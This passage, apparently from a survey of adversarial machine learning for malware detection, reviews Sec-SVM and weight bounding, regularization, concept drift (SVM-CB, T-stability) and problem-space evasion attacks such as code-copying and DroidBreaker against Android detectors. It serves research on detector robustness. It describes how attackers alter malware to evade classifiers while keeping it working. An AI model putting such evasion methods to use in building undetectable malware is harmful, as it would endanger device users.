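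Evenness also doesn't help against an attacker who changes every feature slightly. Demontis illustrates this with one image of a handwritten 9 that an attacker wants a detector to read as an 8. The attack succeeds if the detector's score falls below zero.

| Regularizer | Score after a sparse attack | Score after a dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| l2 (standard SVM) | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| l-infinity | 1.1 | −0.84 |
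| l1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

The sparse attack could change the grey levels by 2,000 in total, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. Only the infinity-norm and octagonal SVMs withstood it. The dense attack, which blurred the image slightly, fooled both, but not the standard SVM or the elastic net. This is a single image, though the pattern matches the theory.

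### Are detectors with few features always weaker?

The l1 SVM's weakness agrees with Arp's finding that an l1 detector lost twice as much detection as an l2 detector when one feature was changed. But *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018) considers a spammer who must evade the filter while keeping the spam effective, and concludes that l1 regularizers are the best defence against sparse attacks. This contradicts the dual-norm argument, by which the best defence against sparse attacks is an l-infinity regularizer. The l1 regularizer also did badly in both Arp's and Demontis's simulated attacks, which is a reason to doubt that the paper's conclusion holds for attackers like theirs.

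*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) disputes the more general idea that using fewer features makes a detector less secure. In its experiments, attackers had to introduce more relative distortion when the detector used fewer features, and the altered items differed more from genuine ones. However, using fewer features could also make detection worse.

Measuring robustness by the share of features an attacker must change can make a small detector look more robust than a large one, even when it takes fewer changes to evade. Changing 3 of 20 features alters 15% of them, while changing 10 of 1,000 alters only 1%. A spammer who edits words by hand would still prefer to make three changes. However, the larger relative change may be easier to notice, which matters if the defender also looks for unusual items.

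Having few zero weights needn't slow a detector down much, because a program that scores an app adds up only the weights of the features it finds. But the extra nonzero weights take up storage, and the program has to look for more features. If all absolute weights are equal, as in the infinity-norm SVM on PDFs, the program can store M once and keep only a sign for each feature. For 10,000 features, the signs take 1.25 kilobytes, compared with 40 kilobytes for 32-bit weights.

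### From even weights to even explanations

A linear detector's weights are the same for every app, but each app contains only some of the features. Melis and colleagues therefore measured how evenly a detector's decision on an app is spread over that app's features. Their measure also works for nonlinear detectors, which don't have a single list of weights.

They used three methods that assign each feature a relevance, meaning its contribution to the decision. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. For a linear detector this is just the feature's weight, whether or not the app has the feature. The second method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so absent features get a relevance of zero. The third, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the path from an empty app to the real one. For a linear detector,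 the last two methods give the same result, and the relevance of each feature the app contains is its weight.

Melis and colleagues then applied both evenness measures to the relevances. The invented app from the beginning, with contributions of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, has an explanation evenness of 4.0 / (3 × 2.0) = 0.67 on the newer measure.

To measure robustness, they added to each malicious app the features that lowered its score most. They converted the detector's loss on the altered app to a number between 0 and 1, e^(−loss), and averaged this over different numbers of added features. A loss of 0 gives 1, and a loss of 1 gives 0.37.

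They tested the standard SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression, ridge regression (which fits the weighted sum to the labels by least squares) and a nonlinear SVM that compares each app with the training apps. They used the Drebin dataset and a newer collection of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. In each of five runs, they trained on 60,000 apps and drew 1,000 malicious apps from the rest for the attack.

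The table gives the correlation between an app's explanation evenness and its robustness, using integrated gradients and the older evenness measure. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Detector | Drebin dataset | Apps from 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
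| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.89 | 0.88 |

For the linear detectors, the relationship was moderate to strong on the Drebin dataset and weaker on the newer apps. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, is 38% for the standard SVM on the Drebin dataset and 21% on the newer apps. For ridge regression on the newer apps, it is 3%. Melis and colleagues describe all the results on the newer apps as significant at the 1% level, but their table lists the ridge correlation as significant only at the 10% level.

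The plain gradient was not useful. It is identical for all apps in a linear detector, so it can't explain any difference between them. For the nonlinear SVM on the newer apps, more even gradients went with less robustness (correlation −0.78).

### Which app or which detector?

These correlations compare apps within one detector, so they help predict which malware will evade it most easily, but an operator usually wants to know which detector to choose. In a linear detector, an attacker who can only add features can use nearly the same negative weights for every app. Differences in robustness between apps must therefore come mainly from their original scores. An app with evidence spread over many features probably tends to have a high score, which would produce the correlation without any difference in the weights.

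Two apps that Melis and colleagues examined in detail show the limits of the measure. One belongs to the FakeInstaller malware family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the other to the Plankton family.

| App | Detector | Evenness, older measure | Evenness, newer measure | Additions needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller | Sec-SVM | 73% | 66% | 31 |
| Plankton | Sec-SVM | 63% | 53% | 39 |
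| Plankton | Nonlinear SVM | 61% | 26% | 31 |

For the Plankton app, Sec-SVM's explanation was more even than the nonlinear SVM's, and disguising the app took more additions. Sec-SVM scored twice as high on the newer measure of evenness, but the number of additions rose by only a quarter. Within Sec-SVM, however, the app with the less even explanation was harder to disguise.

The number of features probably explains this reversal. The published percentages imply that about 43 features contributed to the decision on the FakeInstaller app and about 204 to the decision on the Plankton app. Both evenness measures adjust for the number of features, so they don't reflect the advantage of having more total evidence. When the weights are capped, that advantage can be larger than any difference in evenness.

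Melis and colleagues also compared whole detectors, using each detector's average explanation evenness and its average detection rate after 1 to 50 additions. The two were again related, with most p-values below 1%. Comparing whole detectors is closer to what an operator needs, but this comparison covers only five types of detector.

Explanation evenness is attractive mainly because it is fast to compute. Simulating attacks on a nonlinear detector can take thousands of steps per app, whereas multiplying the gradient by the input takes one gradient calculation. The saving is small for a linear detector with yes-or-no features, because the best attack only requires sorting the weights. An operator can run that attack directly instead of using evenness to estimate robustness.

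### What stronger regularization does by itself

Lowering C is enough to regularize a standard SVM more strongly, meaning that it penalizes large weights more. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) mainly studies why an attack designed for one detector also works on another. It also tests how much regularization helps, by training each type of detector with weak and with strong regularization.

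For the Android test, they trained on 30,000 apps from the Drebin dataset and kept the 5,000 features whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign apps. This selection lowered detection by about 2% on average. They then attacked the detectors with perfect knowledge of them, adding up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps. The table shows the share of malware that the linear detectors missed at 0.5% false positives, a stricter setting than the usual 1%. For ridge regression, a higher α means stronger regularization.

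| Detector | Regularization | No attack | 5 additions | 10 additions | 30 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Weak (C = 100) | 13% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| SVM | Strong (C = 0.01) | 12% | 27% | 56% | 95% |
| Logistic regression | Weak (C = 10) | 7% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Strong (C = 1) | 7% | 57% | 90% | 100% |
| Ridge regression | Weak (α = 1) | 8% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
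| Ridge regression | Strong (α = 10) | 8% | 34% | 92% | 100% |

Strong regularization greatly improved detection after five additions, without visibly reducing detection of unaltered malware. The p-value for this improvement was below 1% for every type of detector, which with ten repetitions is possible only if the strongly regularized version did better every time. But after 30 additions, even the strongly regularized SVM missed 95% of the malware.

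The study attributes the effect to the size of the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss can rise as the attacker changes the features. For a linear detector and an attacker who changes few features, this size is essentially M. The researchers warn against comparing gradient sizes between detectors trained with different algorithms. In a test on handwritten digits, weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest detector to evade.

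A smaller M doesn't protect the detector if all the scores shrink with it, so lowering C must also change how the weight is distributed. The formula for an SVM's weights suggests how, because it limits each training app's influence to C. The size of a negative weight therefore can't exceed C times the number of benign training apps with the feature. If 20 benign apps have it, the limit is 0.2 when C is 0.01 and 2,000 when C is 100. A low C caps the weights of rare features but leaves common features almost unrestricted. This is useful because the attack on the standard SVM in the Drebin experiment relied on negative weights for features that hardly any malware had.

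Strong regularization, like even weights, also made knowing the detector's weights less useful to an attacker. In one test, an attacker who didn't know the weights trained a substitute SVM with the same C on other apps. After five additions, 55% of this attacker's malware evaded the weakly regularized SVM, compared with 98% for an attacker who knew the weights. Against the strongly regularized SVM, the first attacker succeeded with 24% and the second with 27%. Keeping the weights secret would therefore add little protection to a strongly regularized detector.

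### How much is left for the weight bounds?

In the original Sec-SVM experiment, the standard SVM had C = 1 and its detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM withstood fifteen. In the later experiment, the SVM with C = 0.01 still caught 73% of the malware after five additions and 44% after ten, despite a stricter false-positive setting. This suggests that stronger regularization alone could have provided a good part of Sec-SVM's improvement. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments used different numbers of features and the attacker in the later one could not remove any. Neither study compared Sec-SVM directly with an SVM at C = 0.01.

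The results of Melis and colleagues indicate that bounding the weights improves robustness beyond what strong regularization achieves. Because their tuning favoured strong regularization, the standard SVM usually ended up with C = 0.1, a tenth of the value in the original experiment, yet Sec-SVM still stood out as particularly robust. Their tuning also suggests that very strong regularization lowers detection. They also tried C = 0.01, which their rule would have selected if its detection rate had been within about one percentage point of the best.

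Another simple adjustment is to penalize errors on malware more heavily than errors on benign apps, since only malware authors alter their apps to evade detection. According to Demontis, this improved security only slightly.

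## Does bounding carry over to changing malware and nonlinear detectors?

Malware changes even when its authors aren't targeting a particular detector, so a detector trained on last year's apps gradually misses more new malware. Researchers call this concept drift. In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues tried to slow the decline with SVM-CB ("SVM with custom bounds"), which bounds only the weights of features that were becoming misleading. Nonlinear detectors are harder to bound because they have no fixed weight for each feature, and so nothing obvious to limit.

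### Which features age badly

In any month, the average score of malware is the bias plus the sum of w_j · p_j, where p_j is the share of that month's malware that has feature j. The weights stay fixed after training, so the average moves only when the shares do. If p_j changes by m_j per month, feature j moves the average malware score each month by

δ_j = w_j · m_j

This number is the feature's temporal stability, or T-stability. A negative value means the feature is moving malware towards the detection threshold. Angioni and colleagues take w_j from a standard SVM and estimate m_j by fitting a straight line to the monthly shares in the training data.

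A feature's T-stability is negative if the feature has a negative weight and becomes more common in malware, or has a positive weight and becomes less common. The table shows some examples.

| Feature | Weight | Monthly change in share of malware | T-stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address of Google's home page | −0.44 | +4.9 points | −0.021 |
| An address for Facebook's data service | −0.60 | +1.5 points | −0.009 |
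| System message "an app was installed" | +0.70 | −3.2 points | −0.022 |
| System message "the user is present" | +0.80 | −2.6 points | −0.021 |
| Encryption with the old DES cipher | +0.49 | −1.8 points | −0.009 |
| Call that reads Wi-Fi connection details | +0.15 | −2.3 points | −0.003 |

The paper lists 20 such features. Together they lower the average malware score by 0.17 a month, or 1.7 over ten months if the trends continue and nothing offsets them. The standard SVM's average malware score fell below zero after ten months of testing, while the average benign score hardly moved.

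Angioni and colleagues think malware authors add benign-looking features and drop suspicious ones to avoid detection. They may be right, but a Facebook address could also come from a software library that the author included for other reasons. T-stability doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How SVM-CB chooses its bounds

SVM-CB bounds the weights of the 100 features with the most negative T-stability. Angioni and colleagues chose this number by eye, because roughly 100 features caused most of the decline and the rest had values close to zero. Training clips these weights after each step, much as Sec-SVM does, and leaves the other 465,508 unbounded. One version keeps the 100 weights between −0.8 and 0.8, the other between −0.2 and 0.2. The researchers set both limits by hand and suggest automating the choice.

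The procedure calculates T-stability only once, from the standard SVM's weights. When it bounds one feature, training may shift weight to another with the same trend, which then causes some of the same decline. The procedure also fits a straight line to each feature's trend. If a feature's share of malware rises from 10% to 40% by midsummer and returns to 10% by December, the fitted slope is close to zero and SVM-CB does not bound the feature.

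### Two years of later apps

Angioni and colleagues used the same collection of apps from 2014 to 2016 as Melis and colleagues. They trained on the apps from 2014, about 52,000 benign and 5,700 malicious, and tested on each month of 2015 and 2016 except the last two, which together contain only 31 malicious apps.

| Detector | January 2015 | In between | Last reported month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 76.4% | Falls to 28.8% in month 16 | 45.3% (month 21) |
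| SVM-CB, limit 0.8 | 69.4% | Declines more slowly | 43.2% (month 22) |
| SVM-CB, limit 0.2 | Below 70% | Mostly 50% to 60% | 35.8% (month 22) |

The stricter version was the steadiest. It detected less malware than the standard SVM at first and much more in the second year, until a drop at the end. The final figures come from different months, which had 148 and 81 malicious apps, so we can't tell from them which detector was ahead by then.

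These detection rates use each detector's ordinary threshold, so the false-positive rates may differ. Angioni and colleagues therefore also averaged detection over false-positive rates up to 5%. By this measure, the standard SVM again started best but fell behind both versions of SVM-CB around the tenth month.

The bounds may not fully explain SVM-CB's slower decline. Its published objective contains only the hinge loss, without the penalty on large weights, and its training stops after 2,000 steps. Of the 20 listed features, only two have weights above 0.8 in the standard SVM, so the looser limit should have had little effect on them. Yet the version with that limit started seven percentage points lower than the standard SVM and declined more slowly, which suggests the change in training method also mattered.

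Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested the T-stability method over a longer period. They also trained on apps from 2014, but tested on apps from every year up to June 2025, with 357,344 apps in all. The table shows F1 averaged over time.

| Test year | Drebin | Drebin with T-stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.858 | 0.824 |
| 2016 | 0.811 | 0.782 |
| 2018 | 0.724 | 0.718 |
| 2019 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
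| 2021 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| 2025 | 0.595 | 0.636 |

Here the benefit took four years to appear, compared with about ten months in the original test. The different measures may account for part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues note that operators often retrain detectors every year. In the first year, the T-stability method did slightly worse than plain Drebin (0.824 against 0.858), so operators who retrain yearly would replace each detector before the gain appeared. The method looks more useful for a detector that nobody updates, for example because fresh labels are too expensive.

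### Bounding against attackers and against drift

An attacker who changes yes-or-no features can pick the most useful one, so the damage depends on the largest weight among the features the attacker can change, regardless of that feature's trend. Drift combines many small shifts, so its effect depends on the sum of w_j · m_j over all features, in which favourable trends offset harmful ones. Capping 100 weights may remove most of the decline from drift, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can turn to other features with large weights.

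Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, SVM-CB was harder to evade than Drebin but easier to evade than Sec-SVM, and that its average F1 over time was slightly lower than that of either detector.

Bounding a weight can sometimes limit both evasion and the effect of changes in malware over time. Adding Google's address to a malicious app lowers its score by 0.44, and as the address becomes more common in malware, the average malware score falls by 0.021 a month. Limiting the address's weight to −0.2 reduces these drops to 0.2 and 0.010 a month.

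The features that change fastest may often be the easiest for an attacker to edit. In *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2024) compared features in apps from early 2020 with those in apps from 2017 to 2019. They found that 60% of the names of activities (an app's screens) and 34% of the network addresses were new, but none of the system calls or hardware components were. Developers choose names and addresses freely, so an attacker can easily change them too.

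Removing these features doesn't work well. When Minnei and colleagues trained a detector without the names of app components, it caught less malware in every quarter from spring 2020 to mid-2022. Variants of known malware often reuse old parts, so the names still carry information. Minnei and colleagues consider reducing the influence of such features, as SVM-CB does, more promising. But a bound can't help with a name that first appears after training, because the detector has no weight for it.

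In other cases the two purposes require different bounds. For example, the system message "the user is present", which an app declares in its manifest that it listens for, has a weight of 0.80. If an attacker can't remove this declaration without breaking the malware, a large positive weight is safe from evasion. But newer malware uses the message less and less, so the same weight makes the detector become outdated faster.

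The opposite happens with a benign feature that hardly any malware has. If the share of malware with the feature stays constant, its T-stability is zero and SVM-CB does not bound its weight, however negative. The attack on the standard SVM in the Drebin experiment relied on such features. T-stability would identify them as unstable only after many malware authors had begun to use them and the operator had retrained the detector on the new apps.

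Sec-SVM's training allows a separate bound for every weight, so an operator worried about both problems could give each feature the stricter of the two limits. Each set of limits would remove some of the evidence the detector uses, and together they could reduce detection substantially. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) calls the interaction between the two problems "insufficiently characterized".

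### Nonlinear detectors have no weight to cap

A nonlinear SVM scores an item by comparing it with the training items:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i) + b

Here α_i is the influence of training item i, positive for malicious items and negative for benign ones. The function k, called a kernel, measures similarity and is 1 for identical items. Two common kernels are

- the Laplacian kernel, e^(−γ · ‖x − x_i‖₁), and
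- the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, e^(−γ · ‖x − x_i‖₂²),

where γ sets how quickly similarity fades as two items differ more.

In a nonlinear SVM, changing one feature alters the item's similarity to many training items, and the effect on the score depends on the item's other features, so no single number serves as the feature's weight. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem on regularization to nonlinear SVMs, but they measured disturbances in the transformed space that the kernel creates. An attacker edits the original features, and changing even one of them can change many coordinates in that space. A penalty on large weights in the transformed space is therefore weak evidence of how many edits the detector can withstand.

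*Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) proposed choosing the kernel and its settings with the attack in mind. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017), a doctoral thesis, explains why. Suppose an attacker alters a file until it resembles nothing in the training data. Its similarity to every training file drops to nearly zero, and its score approaches the bias term b. If b is negative, the detector passes the file even though it looks like no known benign file. If b is zero or more, the detector flags it, so the attacker has to imitate benign files closely. However, the detector may then also flag unusual but harmless files.

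Russu's recommendations for an attacker who changes few features are:

- Use the Laplacian kernel, because it measures differences in the same way as the attack.
- Penalize training errors on malicious items less than errors on benign ones. The penalty C limits each item's influence, so this puts a lower cap on the α_i of malicious items.
- Use a smaller γ for malicious training items, so that altered malware still counts as similar to known malware.

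The first recommendation makes no difference for Drebin, because its features are yes-or-no. Both distances then equal the number of features that differ, so the two kernels are identical. The choice matters for detectors whose features are counts, such as the number of function calls in a PDF file.

Changing five yes-or-no features reduces a malicious file's similarity to its original version from 1 to 0.61 when γ is 0.1, but only to 0.95 when γ is 0.01. However, a small γ also makes benign and malicious files look more alike, which can make them harder to separate.

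Russu supports the advice with an upper limit on how far an attack can lower the score:

Σ α_i k(x, x_i) · (1 − e^(−γD))

where D is the size of the change, measured as in the kernel. This limit does not hold in general. It accounts for the file's falling similarity to malicious training items but not for its rising similarity to benign ones. If b is zero or more, the formula would make evasion impossible, yet an attacker who reproduces all of a benign file's features gets that file's score. The recommendations may still help, but they come without a guarantee like the one that a weight cap gives a linear detector.

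### Tests on PDF and Flash files

Russu tested the Laplacian SVM on 17,826 PDF files containing JavaScript, of which 12,592 were malicious. Russu kept 100 features, which counted calls to JavaScript functions, then trained the detectors on 5,000 files and simulated a sparse attack on another 5,000. At 1% false positives, the Laplacian SVM withstood the attack better with either unequal penalties or unequal values of γ than in its ordinary form. Unequal penalties helped more, although they had helped linear SVMs only slightly.

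The results appear as curves without exact figures. The comparison also had no RBF or linear SVM, so it doesn't show whether the Laplacian kernel itself made evasion harder. To choose the settings, Russu simulated attacks during tuning. This took a lot of computation, which partly defeated the aim of a defence that takes as little computation to train as an ordinary SVM.

Han and Rubinstein (2018) seem to contradict the advice to use a smaller γ, which makes the score change more smoothly. In tests on handwritten digits and spam, they made nonlinear SVMs significantly more robust by carefully making the kernel less smooth. Their attack followed the gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest. With a less smooth kernel, the score can be almost flat far from the training data, so the attack has no direction to follow. Their result may partly reflect this weakness of the attack,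 and a different search might still find a way past the detector.

Russu also tried to enclose the benign files when defending random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. A second detector learned only what benign files look like, and a third combined its output with the forest's. Russu then simulated attackers who added function calls from benign files to malicious PDF and Flash files. The forest alone was quite vulnerable, especially on Flash files, while the combination was much more secure and performed about as well as the best forest on unaltered files. But these attackers only imitated benign files and did not target the combined detector. An attacker who knew about the second detector could choose additions that look less unusual.

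## Can attackers still evade Sec-SVM with working apps?

Researchers have evaded Sec-SVM with modified malware that still installs and runs, and their strongest attacks succeeded against it about as often as against the standard SVM. Bounded weights forced attackers to change more features, but this took little extra work. Pierazzi and colleagues showed this with an attack that copies code from benign apps into malware. Scano and colleagues, some of whom helped develop Sec-SVM, later found that many apps altered in this way no longer behaved as before. They then built a more reliable attack, DroidBreaker, which needed far fewer changes.

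### From a row of numbers to a real app

The original Sec-SVM experiment simulated attacks in feature space. A problem-space attack changes the app itself, and the detector then extracts a new row of features from the modified app. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that problem-space attacks require expert knowledge of how apps work, whereas feature-space attacks only change numbers.

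An attacker who knows which row of feature values would pass the detector still needs a working app that produces it, and there is no general method for finding one. Feature extraction discards most of an app's content, so many apps share the same row, and some rows match no working app. Problem-space attackers therefore usually start with changes they know how to make to an app and check which features each change affects.

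Pierazzi and colleagues set four requirements for such changes:

- The attacker can make them automatically.
- The malware still does what it did before.
- The app looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive simple cleaning, such as a program that deletes unused code before the detector runs.

Meeting these requirements usually changes features that the attacker did not want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, an attacker may want to add a web address typical of benign apps, but code that actually uses the address also contains system calls, which may need a permission.

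For a linear detector, the combined effect is easy to calculate once the attacker knows which features a piece of code brings along. Inserting the piece lowers the score by

−Σ w_j

where the sum runs over the features in the piece that the app does not already have.

In an invented example, a detector's weights are all 0.25 or −0.25, and a malicious app scores 1.9. If the attacker could add benign features one at a time, eight would be enough to evade detection. If instead each available piece of code adds six benign features and two suspicious ones, it lowers the score by 1.0. Two pieces with no features in common lower the app's score to −0.1. The attacker has then changed 16 features, twice the minimum, in only two edits.

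Counting changed features can also understate the attacker's work. A system call may appear in dozens of places in an app's code, and its feature changes from 1 to 0 only when the attacker has hidden them all.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved two results that connect feature space and problem space. First, suppose the permitted changes to an app's feature row include everything that changes to the app can produce. If none of those permitted changes gets a malicious app past the detector, then no change to the app does either. Second, if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the row into a working app, then every successful feature-space attack can be carried out with a working app. Real attackers can usually do this for some permitted changes but not all. A feature-space test can therefore show that a detector is safe from a certain kind of attacker, but not how much work a successful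 attack would take.

### Copying code from benign apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the detector's weights. Their program collected pieces of code from benign apps, each built around a feature with a negative weight, and discarded any piece whose side effects outweighed the benefit. It also rejected pieces that would add several permissions, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous, because these could arouse suspicion. For each malicious app, it chose the pieces that lowered the score most and inserted them together. The inserted code never runs, so in principle the malware behaves as before.

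The data consisted of 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and attacked malware from the rest. They ignored the apps' dates when splitting the data so that concept drift would not inflate the attack's success rate. They attacked only malware that the detector had caught, which excluded nearly a third of the test malware for Sec-SVM.

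One version of the attack stopped once the app's score fell below zero, and the other continued until the score was typical of a benign app. In both, every app that the insertion tool processed without error evaded the detector.

| Detector | Target score | Apps processed without error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | Just below zero | 89.5% |
| Standard SVM | Typical of benign apps | 85.0% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below zero | 80.4% |
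| Sec-SVM | Typical of benign apps | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in the research software they used, so they leave these apps out of the success rate. But errors were more common where the attack had to insert more code. If these apps count as failed attacks, the attacker evaded the standard SVM with about 90% of the detected malware and Sec-SVM with about 80%, or some 3,300 apps. Bounded weights may thus have given a little protection only because inserting more code triggered more bugs, an advantage that better software would remove.

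An attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade the standard SVM, more than 50 on average. Even so, the program usually modified an app in under two minutes and never took more than about 33 minutes. It spent nearly all of this time inserting code rather than choosing it.

Pierazzi and colleagues also compared overall statistics of the altered apps with those of benign ones. Apps that evaded Sec-SVM tended to have slightly higher values than those that evaded the standard SVM. The vast majority of altered apps stayed within a range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. That range is wide, and an app near its upper end on several statistics at once might still look unusual. The researchers describe the comparison as only qualitative.

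They conclude that counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues did, overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM. The argument is strong when a program makes the changes, because each additional feature then takes a little computing time and no thought from the attacker. But it depends on the altered malware still working.

### Did the altered malware still work?

To show that the altered apps still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on the design of the attack, since inserted code that never runs shouldn't change what the malware does. They also installed and started the apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. In *Problem-Space Evasion Attacks in the Android OS*, a survey of work from 2012 to 2022, Berger, Dvir and Hajaj (2022) list more than a dozen attack papers, including the original Sec-SVM paper, with no test of whether the altered apps worked.

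An app that starts normally may still have lost its harmful function, because malware often works in the background. Scano and colleagues therefore ran each altered app and its original on a real phone and compared their behaviour. They used a real phone because some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator. For four minutes, a program operated each app while another recorded its calls to system functions. An altered app passed if it ran without a fatal error, never used the added calls and still made the calls recorded from the original.

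They applied this test to DroidBreaker, AdvDroidZero, ADE and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. AdvDroidZero, from 2023, also copies parts of benign apps but doesn't require knowledge of the detector. ADE, from 2020, adds or disguises single items in an app. It produced no apps from the researchers' own data, so they tested apps that its developers had released.

| Attack | Packaged and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Behaved as before |
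|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, known weights | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE, released apps | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The first row has only four apps because the original code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin's standard SVM. It built none against Sec-SVM. One repair allowed the tool to insert code again, but the resulting apps crashed at startup because the tool had added faulty classes. A second repair removed those classes. For this version, the paper's text gives 38 apps that behaved as before, while its table gives 32.

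These failures don't necessarily mean the original results were wrong. Scano and colleagues found that the attack depended heavily on the versions of several software tools, and they tried various combinations after contacting the attack's developers. Code that worked with the original versions may fail with different ones several years later.

The behaviour test is also strict. Two runs of the same app can make different calls, so some of the 12 or 18 failures may be false alarms. Scano and colleagues think the conditions that keep the inserted code from running also disturbed the malware's own code. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from apps that broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged, and the other two came from gaps in the recording.

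A failure rate of a third wouldn't stop an attacker who can alter thousands of apps automatically, because they can run the same kind of test and release only the apps that pass. Broken apps matter more to an attacker who needs one particular piece of malware to evade detection.

### Smaller edits

DroidBreaker adds single items to an app, such as a permission or a web address, or disguises items already there, rather than transplanting large pieces of code. Before an attack, it discards edits that would prevent the app from being rebuilt.

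To predict side effects, Scano and colleagues use a table E with one row for each feature and one column for each possible edit. An entry is +1 if the edit switches the feature on, −1 if it switches it off and 0 if it has no effect. For a linear detector, the change in score from edit i is then approximately

Σ w_j E_ji

where the sum runs over all features j. The attacker ranks the edits by this number instead of ranking the features by weight.

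The two rankings can differ. Suppose disguising a suspicious call would lower the score by 0.5 but also switch on another feature with a weight of 0.5. The score would then stay the same, so adding a benign feature with a weight of −0.1 would be better. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to predict side effects exactly. But Scano and colleagues found that, for Drebin's features, simple text matching was enough to fill in the table.

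The detectors were trained on 89,335 apps from 2014 to 2017, and the attacks were tested on 100 malicious apps from 2018 that the detectors had caught. As before, the attacker knew the weights. DroidBreaker, the repaired attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, and a simulated feature-space attack that could change each feature separately all evaded both detectors every time. The table shows how many features each attack changed on average.

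| Attack | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated feature-space attack | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Repaired code-copying attack, as planned | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Repaired code-copying attack, in the finished app | 20.7 | 26.6 |

A single change was enough for nearly every app to evade the standard SVM. DroidBreaker needed about six times as many changes to evade Sec-SVM, but the code-copying attack needed only 1.3 times as many. The code-copying attack adds so many unplanned features that the difference between the detectors almost disappears.

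DroidBreaker also needed no more changes than the simulated attack. Its edits come close to the ideal case in Pierazzi and colleagues' second result, where the attacker can turn any permitted change to the row into a working app. For such an attacker, the number of changed features is a reasonable measure of the number of edits. DroidBreaker altered 8.6 parts of each app on average and made the file 0.17% larger, whereas the code-copying attack altered 913.5 parts and made it nearly 24% larger.

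These results weaken the objection to Sec-SVM somewhat, because counting features does not always exaggerate its robustness and the sixfold increase over the standard SVM is real. But an attacker can still easily make six small automatic edits.

### Why one test needed 50 changes and another six

The difference between more than 50 changed features and 6.2 comes partly from the detectors and data and partly from the attacks. The repaired code-copying attack changed 26.6 features when Scano and colleagues ran it on their own Sec-SVM, whereas the same basic method had changed more than 50 in the test by Pierazzi and colleagues. So roughly half of the difference is not due to DroidBreaker's smaller edits.

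The age of the malware is one possible reason. Scano and colleagues attacked apps that were newer than the training data, and such malware tends to score closer to zero. Pierazzi and colleagues mixed the dates, so their detector was trained on malware from the same period as the apps they attacked.

The number of changes an attacker needs also depends on the weight bounds. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the weights at 0.2 or 0.25. Raising the cap from 0.25 to 0.5 could halve the number of changes if the score stayed the same. Scano and colleagues don't state which bounds they used.

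The number of changes also depends on the target score. Both groups used zero as the threshold, but the bias learned in training determines how far above zero a typical malicious app scores. Pierazzi and colleagues also ran attacks that aimed for a typical benign score, which requires more changes. They don't say whether the figure of 50 includes these attacks.

The rest of the gap, from 26.6 to 6.2, comes from the method of attack. Half of the 26.6 features were side effects of importing the copied code's dependencies. The 13.3 planned changes were still about twice DroidBreaker's 6.2, because the code-copying attack has to take each piece of code whole and can only add features. DroidBreaker can also disguise suspicious features, so it can use both positive and negative weights.

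In the original Sec-SVM experiment, Sec-SVM still caught 60% of the malware after fifteen changes, at a threshold set for 1% false positives. The averages of 50 and 6.2 are the numbers of changes needed to get a malicious app past the detector, so neither is comparable with that fifteen. Working with real apps does not explain the low average of 6.2, because the simulated attack on the same detector needed just as few changes.

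### Could a defender clean the apps first?

Pierazzi and colleagues criticised earlier attacks that only added entries to the manifest, because a defender could detect and ignore permissions that the app never uses. They designed their own attack to make the inserted code hard for automatic analysis to recognise as unused. Many of DroidBreaker's additions also do nothing when the app runs, and some are manifest entries with no corresponding code.

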